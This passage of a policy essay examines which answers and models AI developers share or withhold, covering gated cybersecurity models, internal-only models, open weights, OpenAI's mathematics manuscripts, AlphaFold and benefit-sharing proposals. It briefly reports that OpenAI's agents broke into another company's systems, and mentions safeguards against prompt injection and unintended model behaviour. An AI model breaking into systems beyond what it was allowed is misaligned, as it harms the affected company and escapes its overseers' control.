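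Rival suppliers seem to matter most when a holder is protecting a lead. The United States relaxed its rules on encryption and offered to share gaseous diffusion after foreigners had found alternatives, but it tightened its chip controls in 2023 when Huawei made progress. Lenacapavir had a competitor in cabotegravir, whose owner had licensed generic versions in 2022, but there is no direct evidence that this influenced Gilead. A healthier Zambian population would not have threatened the position of Gilead or the American government. Most of the support for the other three conditions comes from cases like lenacapavir, where sharing hardly threatened the holder's relative position.

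## What AI developers release today and what they keep back

AI developers have more reason to protect a lead than Gilead did in Africa, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers. But a developer earns nothing from a model, the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT, until people outside the company can use it, so developers usually put their best models on sale quickly.

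In late 2026, AI developers sell their newest model to anyone who pays, give it first to organisations they have chosen, sell it with some abilities blocked, or keep it in-house. They often combine several of these practices for one model.

### The newest models on general sale

Four companies launched eight models over ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a guide for programmers. Any customer could buy seven of them at launch, including Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's new top model. Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at a price 20% below its predecessor's, as The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported.

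People who don't pay sometimes wait longer for new models. Google left out free users when it began selling Gemini 4 Argon in October. OpenAI began selling its first GPT-6 model in September and started rolling GPT-6 out worldwide in ChatGPT on 7 October, according to its list of releases. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a programme that gives 100,000 researchers free access to the company's best ChatGPT models.

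These sales are strong evidence against the claim that holders share only what they no longer need, because the developers use the same models in their own work. Google's Chrome engineers, for example, used Argon to revise hundreds of files, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

The weak form of the claim still holds, because developers sell access to their models but keep the models on their own computers. None of the eight November models can be downloaded. Anthropic has said that it will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, so someone who bought access on the first day could expect to use it for at least a year. After that, a business built on the model depends on Anthropic continuing to offer it.

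### Chosen organisations and blocked abilities

Developers have released models in stages since at least 2019. That February, OpenAI published only a small version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full one to produce misleading text. It published larger versions over the following months. By the time it released the full model in November, it was withholding very little, because two graduate students had released their own copy in August.

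The main worry today is cybersecurity. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner fix them or help an attacker break in. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale in spring 2026 for this reason, according to The State of AI. It gave the model to companies in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. FoxxeLabs' *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Challenge Anthropic's Gated Approach* lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft and Google among them.

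Google is one of Anthropic's main rivals in AI. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to protect its relative position, Google would have been among the last companies to get the model. Concern about the model's dangers explains the limited release much better. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to include Google and Amazon, which are large investors in the company and supply much of its computing power.

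By November Anthropic was selling the public a model of this kind with more safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price, but Mythos 5.2 has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, and most of its buyers must pass a verification programme. A shortage of computing capacity would not explain this difference in access, because the same question presumably takes about as much computing on either.

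OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to business customers in Daybreak, its programme for approved cybersecurity users. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*. OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown software flaws and write attacks on them without human help. The company blocked the strongest of these abilities for both groups, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* reports.

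Danger again seems the best explanation. OpenAI had paused some of its own work on Astra in August until it could add stricter safeguards, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the release took longer than the company had hoped. Like President Carter when he deferred reprocessing, OpenAI accepted a setback to its own plans, which makes its stated reason more believable.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to selected cybersecurity partners. They may not resell or share their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google said that it needed to strengthen four kinds of safeguard before a wider release: protections against misuse, protections against prompt injection (instructions to the model hidden in a document or web page), monitoring for behaviour that Google did not intend, and barriers around the systems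 where the model runs. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that developers, businesses and consumers could use the model.

| Model | First outside users | General sale | What ordinary buyers did not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | Withheld | The whole model |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Planned within days | The strongest cyber abilities |
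| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | A version without cyber guardrails |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Withheld | The whole model |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 9 November | Mythos 5.2, with fewer safeguards |

Argon's 13-day delay is very short by the standards of vaccines or reactors, and all of it may have been *U*, the unavoidable part of a delay. The lasting difference between the public and internal versions is in their guardrails. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes Google as saying that trusted defenders and its internal teams would get Argon without guardrails. So the company is using a less restricted version than the one it sells to the public, and comparing version numbers would not reveal this.

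Google had treated a smaller model in a similar way on 21 July. Quartz (2026) reported that it restricted 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners because both attackers and defenders could use it, and released two other models to everyone the same day. The two public models were more general, which is easier to explain if Google was worried about one particular use than if it wanted to keep its most valuable work to itself.

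However, the gap in cybersecurity may be growing. OpenAI divides Daybreak into two tiers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Daybreak Blue offers general models adapted for defence, while Daybreak Red offers models trained specially to find flaws and test attacks. In November, OpenAI gave a limited number of Red customers GPT‑6 Cyber (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). OpenAI says this model beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse them, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Chosen customers therefore get a model that is more capable in this field as well as less restricted.

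Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* presents early access as a way to help governments, hospitals and telephone companies build defences before new threats arrive. The argument is reasonable, but it lets the developer decide who counts as a defender. The Vanguard USA cites security researchers who say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download other companies' models and remove the guardrails. The strength of their complaint depends on how good the downloadable models are.

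Developers' promises to hold back a dangerous model altogether have hardly been tested. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King of Google DeepMind said that the company would not launch a model that reached a critical level of capability without adequate safeguards, and that none had reached it. Astra reached OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity, which delayed and restricted its sale, but OpenAI released it after adding safeguards that it judged sufficient.

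### How long models stay in-house

Developers rarely announce when they start using a new model themselves, so outsiders usually can't calculate the full delivery lag. Published results sometimes give a minimum. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten old mathematical problems in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It had obtained them with an internal version of Astra, according to Willison (2026). Astra's first outside customers got access 33 days after the solutions were released.

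OpenAI has kept a later model in-house for longer. The model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, on 5 September. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the model as not public on 29 November, 85 days later. OpenAI sold other new models in the meantime, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but has not explained how the unreleased one is related to them.

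OpenAI has publicized results from models before releasing them since at least July 2025, when it announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reported that OpenAI published the solutions but had no plans to release a model of that ability for several months. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems.

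A few weeks or months of testing would explain much of this delay. But a developer also benefits from having a model that its competitors don't, especially if the model helps it build the next one. Outsiders can't tell whether a developer is holding a model back for testing or for this advantage until it finishes testing and still doesn't sell the model.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, change it and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. Published weights easily pass the cut-off test, but the developer can't recall them if someone misuses the model.

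Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. It measured how long downloadable models took to match a closed model's score on an index that combines results from many tests. A year earlier, it had compared models on individual tests and found lags of 5 to 22 months. The change of method could explain part of the difference, and the gap in late 2026 may differ from both estimates.

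The three-month lag mostly measures how fast other companies catch up, not how long closed developers choose to wait. Most of the leading downloadable models come from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, which train their own models despite American limits on the chips they can buy. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve no more credit for the lag than the Chamberlens do for Palfijn's forceps. The estimate also leaves out models that developers have not announced, so downloadable models could be further behind the best model in existence.

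The differences between what a single company releases and what it keeps back are better evidence that developers are making a choice. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not those of the more powerful Gemini line. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models, but in November it offered Qwen4-Max only as a paid service. Both companies could publish the weights of their best models on the day of launch and have decided not to.

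Elon Musk's company xAI has come closest to a rule of releasing models once it has replaced them. Musk said in February 2025 that it would publish each version of its Grok model once the next was fully out. In August 2025 it released the weights of Grok 2.5, which he described as its best model of the previous year. By then xAI was selling Grok 4, so the release lagged by about two generations and a year. The licence forbade using the weights to train competing models, a condition that protects xAI's competitive position but does little to reduce danger.

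xAI's release of the Grok 2.5 weights is the clearest AI example of sharing only what has been superseded. The weights were still useful to researchers and small companies, who could study and adapt the model without asking xAI. But xAI gave up very little revenue by releasing them, since few customers would have paid for Grok 2.5 when better models were on sale.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

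On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of new mathematical results but kept back the model that produced them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the results, which came from the same internal model that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results.

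OpenAI put the manuscripts online under an open licence. It added summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups and an estimate that the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, its expensive subscription. For about 42% of the main results, it included a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

OpenAI withheld the model, its name and the prompts. An advisory group of mathematicians had recommended publishing the prompts and the computing cost of each result, but OpenAI published neither, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, argued that until others can use the model, people should treat the claim that single prompts produced most of the papers as unverified. He also wanted OpenAI to list the problems the model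 had failed to solve.

The answers are useful without OpenAI's continued help, because nobody can take back a proof that others have copied and understood, but understanding the proofs is difficult. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was probably correct but they had learned very little from it so far. Experts found a significant error in three of the 722 manuscripts within two days, and OpenAI withdrew those three. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release had begun a new era for mathematics. Both could be right, since a badly written proof can still be a major result.

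None of this explains why OpenAI published some things and kept others. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts were the results the company considered significant enough to publish. The model failed on thousands of the problems, according to OpenAI. If that means at least 2,000, it solved at most 2,000. If each of the 372 groups also answers one problem, OpenAI could have left out anywhere from zero to about 1,600 solved problems. Some of those may have been trivial and others valuable, but these figures don't show which.

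It is just as hard to tell why OpenAI is keeping the model. OpenAI says that it is "working to responsibly release the model", which suggests that it is worried about danger, and its agents had broken into another company's systems in July. It may also need the computing capacity for its own research, or want to stay ahead of Anthropic and Google. By the end of November, OpenAI had neither sold the model to everyone except competitors, which would suggest that it was protecting its lead, nor given early access to mathematicians who accept safeguards, which would suggest that its concern was danger.

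The one piece of direct evidence about rivalry concerns credit for a paper. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. According to Buckmaster, as summarised in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI offered to wait for him to publish or let him write up its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because Anthropic was a competitor.

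Rivalry also seems to have sped up publication. OpenAI started its attempt after hearing rumours that others had solved major problems, and it published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) three days after its agents finished. In mathematics, credit goes to whoever publishes first, so a secret proof loses value as rivals get closer to finding one. The same pressure would not apply to an answer that a company could use or sell in secret.

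OpenAI delayed one important answer. On 26 October it announced three more results and released two of them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that OpenAI held back the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind much of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it was satisfied on 10 November and published about a million lines of Lean code. The written proof stayed private, without explanation, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

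Relative position is a poor explanation for this delay, because the physicist Edward Witten expects the result to change little in how physicists work. Fear of embarrassment is more plausible, because a Cambridge team had just shown that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes did not match its written proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that in November Alpöge, working with Claude, also released 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but no paper in English to explain the proof. Such code lets others confirm an answer well before they can learn much from it.

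Sharing software flaws is a harder test of generosity than sharing proofs, because a secret flaw is valuable to an attacker and loses most of that value once the software's owner fixes it. OpenAI officials said that GPT-6 Cyber had found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and developed attacks on 948 in the core of the Linux operating system. According to the Vanguard USA's summary of press reports, OpenAI reported all of these to the software's owners, who fixed them. OpenAI gave up an advantage by doing so, but it also made the software that it and its customers use safer. Outsiders can count only the flaws that a developer reports, so they can't tell how many it keeps secret.

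### Free protein structures and private drug design

Google DeepMind has shared scientific answers on a much larger scale. Its AlphaFold 2 system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, which helps biologists work out what the protein does. In July 2021, about eight months after AlphaFold 2 won a major prediction contest, DeepMind published the system's code. It also worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute to open a database of predicted structures that academics and companies may use for free. The database offered about 350,000 structures at first and more than 200 million a year later.

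DeepMind shared both the answers and the system that produced them while that system was still the best available. A university group published a competing program at about the same time, so keeping the system secret would not have protected DeepMind's lead for long. But the competition did not oblige DeepMind to compute 200 million structures and give them away.

DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, then set up a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, to design drugs. In May 2024 the two companies presented AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. Outsiders got a free website that limited daily use, banned commercial use and could not test most drug-like molecules. Isomorphic could use the full system, including in its partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis, which were worth up to nearly $3 billion.

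More than a thousand scientists signed a letter objecting that they could not check a paper published without its code. DeepMind released the code that November and gave academics the weights on request, but still barred commercial use. That restriction makes sense if Alphabet wanted to protect Isomorphic's commercial position. It is hard to explain as a safety measure, because a careless academic could do as much harm as a drug company.

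The protection was partial, because in the same month researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a program of similar accuracy that companies could use freely. In February 2026, Isomorphic said that its new drug-design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on molecules and proteins unlike those in its training data. It did not publish the system or enough detail for others to build one.

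The shape of a natural protein is useful to thousands of laboratories at once, and DeepMind gained credit each time one of them used it. But a company that discloses a promising new drug molecule before filing a patent can lose the right to exclude competitors, and with it most of the profit.

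## Which answers the holders of a superhuman question-answering system would share

The release inequality compares what a holder gains by giving (*g* + *c*) with what it loses (*u* + *r* + *h*). Sharing an answer does not use it up, so the own-use term *u* nearly vanishes once the answer exists. The cost *c* of keeping it is usually small too, because an answer needs no cold store and nobody has to pay to destroy it. What remains is roughly

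*g* > *r* + *h*.

The holder releases an answer when the goodwill, credit or payment it gets in return is worth more than the lead it gives up and the harm it expects from misuse.

Time on the system is still scarce, so the holders' own needs affect which questions it works on more than which finished answers they share. Farmers in a poor country could wait years for help with a local pest simply because nobody with access had thought to ask about it.

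If this reasoning is right, holders will choose which answers to share mainly by how decisive they are, and age will matter much less than it did for vaccines. They could share an answer that threatens nobody's position the day the system produces it, but keep one that would win a war or corner a market secret for decades. This is an inference from the inequality and from cases about other technologies, as nobody has yet observed the holder of a general superhuman oracle making such choices.

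### Six questions

The scores below run from 0 (none) to 5 (very large). They are rough judgements about a state deciding whether to publish an answer to everyone. Here *u* is the running time the holder would spend on recipients' follow-up questions, such as how to manufacture the vaccine.

| Question | *g* | *c* | *u* | *r* | *h* | Gains minus losses | How the answer loses value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
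| How to prove a famous conjecture | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +4 | The credit goes when someone else publishes, but the mathematics lasts |
| How to make a highly effective malaria vaccine | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +2 | Over decades |
| How to stop a crop disease | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | Over several years, as the disease evolves |
| Where a flaw lies in widely used software | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Almost at once, when the software's owner fixes it |
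| How to make better chips | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | −4 | Over a few years, as rivals catch up |
| How far a rival will go in a negotiation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −5 | When the parties sign a deal |

The proof scores 2 for what its holder would lose by keeping it, because a rival may publish first and take the credit. This helps explain why OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. The holder of a malaria vaccine would gain a great deal of goodwill by sharing it and lose little except patent income. The case for sharing the crop answer is less clear, because an exporting country may profit from a competitor's bad harvest, and an explanation of how a fungus defeats a plant's defences could help someone who wanted to spread the fungus.

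Publishing the software flaw or the negotiating limits would make the answer useless to the holder, as in the treasure game. That counts as a loss of relative position.

Adding the scores treats a point of goodwill as equal to a point of danger, which is questionable. Still, changing any one score by one point would not reverse the prediction for the proof, the malaria vaccine, the chip process or the negotiating limits. Circumstances matter more. The chip process might score 2 on relative position instead of 5 if the only recipient is a close ally, and a malaria vaccine could decide a war between two armies in a malarial region, so a holder cannot sort answers by subject alone.

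The answers that holders would find easiest to share overlap with those that people have the strongest moral claim to. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when a technology is the only way to secure a basic human right, as a medicine may be in an epidemic, urgent need can override a right to exclusive control. They accept that this argument loses its force once basic needs are met, so it supports a claim to the malaria vaccine much better than a claim to the chip process. A holder could satisfy this argument while keeping every decisive answer, although Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also give arguments with a broader scope.

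### How delay turns an answer into a leftover

In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ kept the method secret. Three researchers at MIT found it independently in 1977 and published it as RSA, which later protected much of the world's web traffic. GCHQ acknowledged Cocks's discovery in December 1997. The answer it released was complete and correct, but the public had been using it for twenty years, so the release mainly gave Cocks some credit.

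A small model shows how this can happen without any change to the answer itself. Let *V* be the value to the holder of being the only one with a new chip process, and suppose that it halves every *H* years as rivals catch up. Publishing the process would bring the holder a fixed gain *g* at any time. Leaving misuse aside, the holder waits until its lead is worth no more than *g*, which takes

*t* = *H* × log₂(*V*/*g*).

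If *V* is 100, *g* is 10 and the value halves every year, the holder waits about 3.3 years. If the process also loses value for recipients at the same rate, they get 10% of what it would have been worth to them on the first day.

If the value halves every month instead, the wait falls to 3.3 months, but recipients still get 10% of the original value, because the share that remains is *g*/*V* whatever the rate of decay. A holder whose answers lose value quickly will share them sooner, and an outsider who measured only the delay would wrongly conclude that the holder was generous. The holder may never publish if its gain from publishing fades as fast as its lead.

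A malaria vaccine still works just as well after a delay, so the loss is the deaths it would have prevented in the meantime. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year. If a vaccine could prevent half of those deaths, withholding it for two years would result in about 600,000 more deaths, assuming the vaccination programme was otherwise the same but started two years later.

### Why a holder might keep every decisive answer

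The holder of a superhuman question-answering system can read each answer before deciding whether to share it, whereas a government that withholds uranium enrichment plants has to decide in advance which kinds of technology are too important to share. The holder therefore doesn't need to ban whole subjects and can share nearly all of the answers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system produces 1,000 answers, of which 950 are worth 1 each and 50 are worth 100 each. A holder that releases only the 950 can truthfully say that it shares 95% of its answers, although it shares only about 16% of their value.

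Recipients would also struggle to tell that anything was missing. In 2021 anyone could compare the number of vaccine doses a government had ordered with its country's population, and journalists could report how many were expiring in warehouses. There is no physical stock of unreleased answers for outsiders to count, and they may not know that anyone asked the questions.

A holder's silence can sometimes reveal what it has found. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that a seller who can prove the quality of its goods may gain nothing by staying quiet, because buyers assume the worst. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this argument fails when buyers can't tell whether the seller has any information to disclose. If recipients knew that an oracle had worked on a new chip process, the holder's silence would suggest that the oracle had found a good one. The holder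 can prevent that inference by keeping the question secret as well.

The holder can also release only part of an answer. A ministry might publish a forecast that drought will damage the harvest but keep the districts and dates for its own traders, much as the United States once gave civilians a less accurate GPS signal and kept the accurate one for its military. Unlike vaccine donors, the holder can ask a superhuman adviser which disclosures would bring the most goodwill for the smallest loss of advantage.

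### Why decisive answers could still get out

The argument so far assumes that the holder asks the questions. A company that sells access lets its customers ask them, and it can't review millions of answers individually before sending them. It has to write rules in advance or use automatic filters, which brings back the problem of banning whole subjects. Today's AI developers already use such rules and filters. Their known filters mostly cover cyberattacks and biological weapons, and no comparable filter is known for commercially valuable answers such as better chip designs.

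That is the best evidence against the prediction, but today's customers can usually choose among several developers of similar quality. A company with a large lead could earn more by using some answers itself. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't judge information before seeing it, and has no need to pay for it afterwards. This makes a chip-making process awkward to sell, but its holder can make the chips and sell those instead.

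Competing holders make secrecy less valuable. If each of four rivals independently has a 30% chance of finding the same answer within a year, the holder has only a

0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

chance of still being the only one with it at the end. But rivals do not necessarily make an answer public. Competition speeds up publication in mathematics, but two companies that have found the same chip process may both prefer that a third never learns it. Competition is therefore more likely to spread decisive answers among a few holders than to bring them to everyone else.

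Secrets also leak. The US National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before a group called the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many users had not installed it. In May, criminals used the flaw to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

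Answers can also leak through the people who know them. If 100 people know an answer and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Leaks help recipients most when the answer is short and keeps its value. A rival's negotiating limit is easy to repeat but worthless after the deal. A chip process may fill thousands of pages and be hard to use without the engineers who developed it.

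Some answers help their holder only if others act on them. A country can't stop a crop disease at its border if its neighbours' fields are full of it, and a company can't repair a flaw in another company's software. The United States shared the designs of its nuclear locks with the Soviet Union for a similar reason. Holders may therefore share even highly valuable answers of this kind.

Finally, a holder may not recognise that an answer is decisive. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a military use for number theory, and 33 years later Cocks used it to design a cipher. Officials who published everything that looked harmless would occasionally give away something important.

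Cautious officials would withhold ordinary answers by mistake more often than they would release decisive ones. Suppose that 10 answers in 1,000 are decisive, and that reviewers identify nine of them but mistake a tenth of the ordinary answers for decisive. They would withhold 9 decisive answers and 99 ordinary ones, and release one decisive answer. In practice, a policy of withholding only decisive answers could withhold mostly harmless ones.

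The prediction is most plausible for a government or company that has no close rival, asks its own questions in secret and releases selected results. It is much less plausible for a company that sells access in a competitive market. A system could move from the second situation to the first if its owner drew far enough ahead of its rivals or a government took control of it.

### How far the earlier cases apply

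The vaccine cases are a poor guide to how information would be shared, because donors waited mainly in case they needed the doses themselves. They are still useful evidence about promises to share, since donors kept changing what counted as their own need, and officials could likewise keep changing what counts as "national security".

Nuclear fuel is a closer comparison, because suppliers shared the fuel but withheld the means of making it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that a US-led partnership of allied countries train a powerful model and let users in every member country question it through a central service. The paper compares this service to an enrichment plant that ships low-enriched fuel to power stations.

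However, a reactor uses up its fuel, while people can reuse an answer indefinitely and pass it on. A recipient that has a factory and has learned how to make a malaria vaccine passes the cut-off test for that vaccine, but still fails it for its next question.

The closest match among the earlier cases is Google DeepMind's work on proteins. The company gave away AlphaFold 2's answers while it was still the best system available, but restricted AlphaFold 3, which was more useful for designing drugs. Commercial value explains this difference better than age does, which fits the sorting prediction.

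A drug design is worth a lot of money but would hardly change the balance of power between states. Where national security is at stake, secret software flaws are a better guide to which answers the holders would share. The United States has a formal procedure for deciding which of those flaws to disclose.

### Withholding for safety

Some answers should stay secret even if the holder has no interest in staying ahead. If someone asks how to make a virus spread more easily, a correct answer could lead to deaths in every country, including the holder's own. The holder would be right to refuse, and refusing would not be evidence of hoarding.

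The holders may also have good reasons to delay an answer that looks harmless. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose an international body that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. They expect its early results to include medical breakthroughs, but would have it check that each breakthrough poses no safety risk before releasing it. The body would also vet research before sharing it with scientists in member countries, because a method for making small models safer might make the largest ones more powerful.

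Outsiders can look for signs that a holder is really withholding an answer because it is dangerous. A holder worried about misuse should restrict its own staff's access as well as that of outsiders. It should also look for a safe substitute to share, such as a test or vaccine for a dangerous virus, or a way for software users to protect themselves before a fix is ready. If it refuses to share even the substitute, it probably has another motive.

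But an answer that is dangerous to share often also gives its holders an advantage over others, as uranium enrichment technology did, so it makes sense to review each refusal separately rather than accept or reject danger as a reason in general.

### What existing proposals would share

The best-known proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), would share only money. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's annual output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that.

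In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of about $2.4 trillion of that profit and 20% of about another $2.3 trillion. The total is $488 billion, roughly a tenth of its profit.

An early promise is cheap because no company knows that it will win. For a company with a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060, the expected cost in today's terms is about $650 million, by one estimate. That is some 60% more than Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave in cash that year. The same uncertainty makes it easier to agree on a share of vaccine production before a pandemic.

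The clause would let the company alone decide which answers to share. If the company kept a chip-making process secret and made a fortune from it, recipients would get part of the money. If a government used an oracle to win a negotiation or a war, there might be no profit to share. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that companies would avoid payment through loopholes or clever accounting.

Dennis and colleagues consider money alongside access to AI systems and the resources for building them. A country can spend money on whatever it needs, but governments have a poor record of giving it. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid.

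Access benefits recipients by letting them ask their own questions. But if it comes through the holder's computers, the holder can block topics, and a government that controls access can threaten to end it once recipients depend on it. Dennis and colleagues suggest that holders might exclude the abilities most relevant to national security, but they doubt this would be easy and warn that it could limit the benefits. Such an exclusion would make the predicted sorting part of the agreement.

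The second commitment in *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is to share the benefits of AI with countries that accept common safety rules. They could choose among cash, computing capacity, help in adapting models to local needs and cheaper access to "deployed" frontier models. A holder could meet this commitment while using a better model that it had not deployed. O'Keefe also wants sharing to be designed so that a recipient that breaks the agreement can't keep chips or model weights. The arrangement would deliberately fail the cut-off test, for a defensible reason, though a country that left could still have the answers it had already received.

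Some policy advisers see access as a way to discourage independence. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends helping other countries use AI applications partly to reduce their demand for frontier computing power of their own. The United States had a similar aim when it offered Europe cheap enriched uranium in the 1950s. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, expect current efforts to reinforce the power of the United States and China. They suggest seeking recipients with bargaining power, such as India, whose large market might let it demand access to frontier systems and to the means of developing them.

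Sharing the means of building or running a system transfers much more control. A country with a model's weights and enough computers can ask anything and keep the replies to itself. This is the only option here that fully removes the choice of answers from the original holder, and it is also the most dangerous, because nobody can recall the weights. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, try to combine transferring technology and redistributing profits with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. Someone would still have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous.

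The holders of a jointly run system would decide together which answers to share. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the example of Intelsat, the international organisation that countries founded to own a shared satellite communications system. Forethought's later and more detailed proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would give the United States 52% of the votes in an AI project with eight other founding countries. Deploying a system or releasing its weights would require a two-thirds majority of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

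Most other decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. The outline does not treat the release of a single answer as a major decision. Unless the members agreed otherwise, the United States could therefore be outvoted on whether to deploy the system but could decide alone which answers to publish. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get equity and cheap but restricted access, and would depend on a group of holders instead of one.

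Hausenloy and colleagues go further towards sharing the answers themselves. They point out that giving a scientific result to one more country costs little or nothing, and they want their consortium to distribute its results to all members. But the consortium would also have a monopoly on advanced AI, so no competitor could publish an answer it withheld. Members would therefore need to be very sure of their right to see its results.

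### What outsiders could check or demand

Recipients could ask for a share of the system's running time, perhaps a tenth, for their own questions. They would then no longer depend on the holder to think of their problems. They would also know when the holder refused to answer a question, and could count the refusals.

A quota should specify who pays for the computing time. Dennis and colleagues calculated that a standard ChatGPT subscription in January 2025 cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Recipients would also need to protect their questions, since a government that asks how to survive a bad harvest reveals that it expects one. A neutral body could mix the questions from many countries before passing them on.

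The holder might use a weaker version of the system to answer the questions in the quota. Recipients could test for this by including difficult problems whose answers they already know, or by having a friendly country with full access ask the same question. A holder that recognises the test questions could pass either test by using the full system for those alone.

Another demand is release by default, with exceptions that end on a fixed date unless the holder renews them. The United States has used a version of this rule for software flaws. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) makes disclosure the default unless the government has an overriding interest in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

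An agency that finds a new flaw submits it with a recommendation. Other agencies have five business days to respond if the flaw affects their work, and a board of officials from several departments settles disagreements. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the agency should tell the software's maker within seven business days when possible. If the board decides to keep it secret, it reconsiders every year.

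The yearly review seems to have some effect. The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten it had reconsidered from earlier years, according to the *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies.

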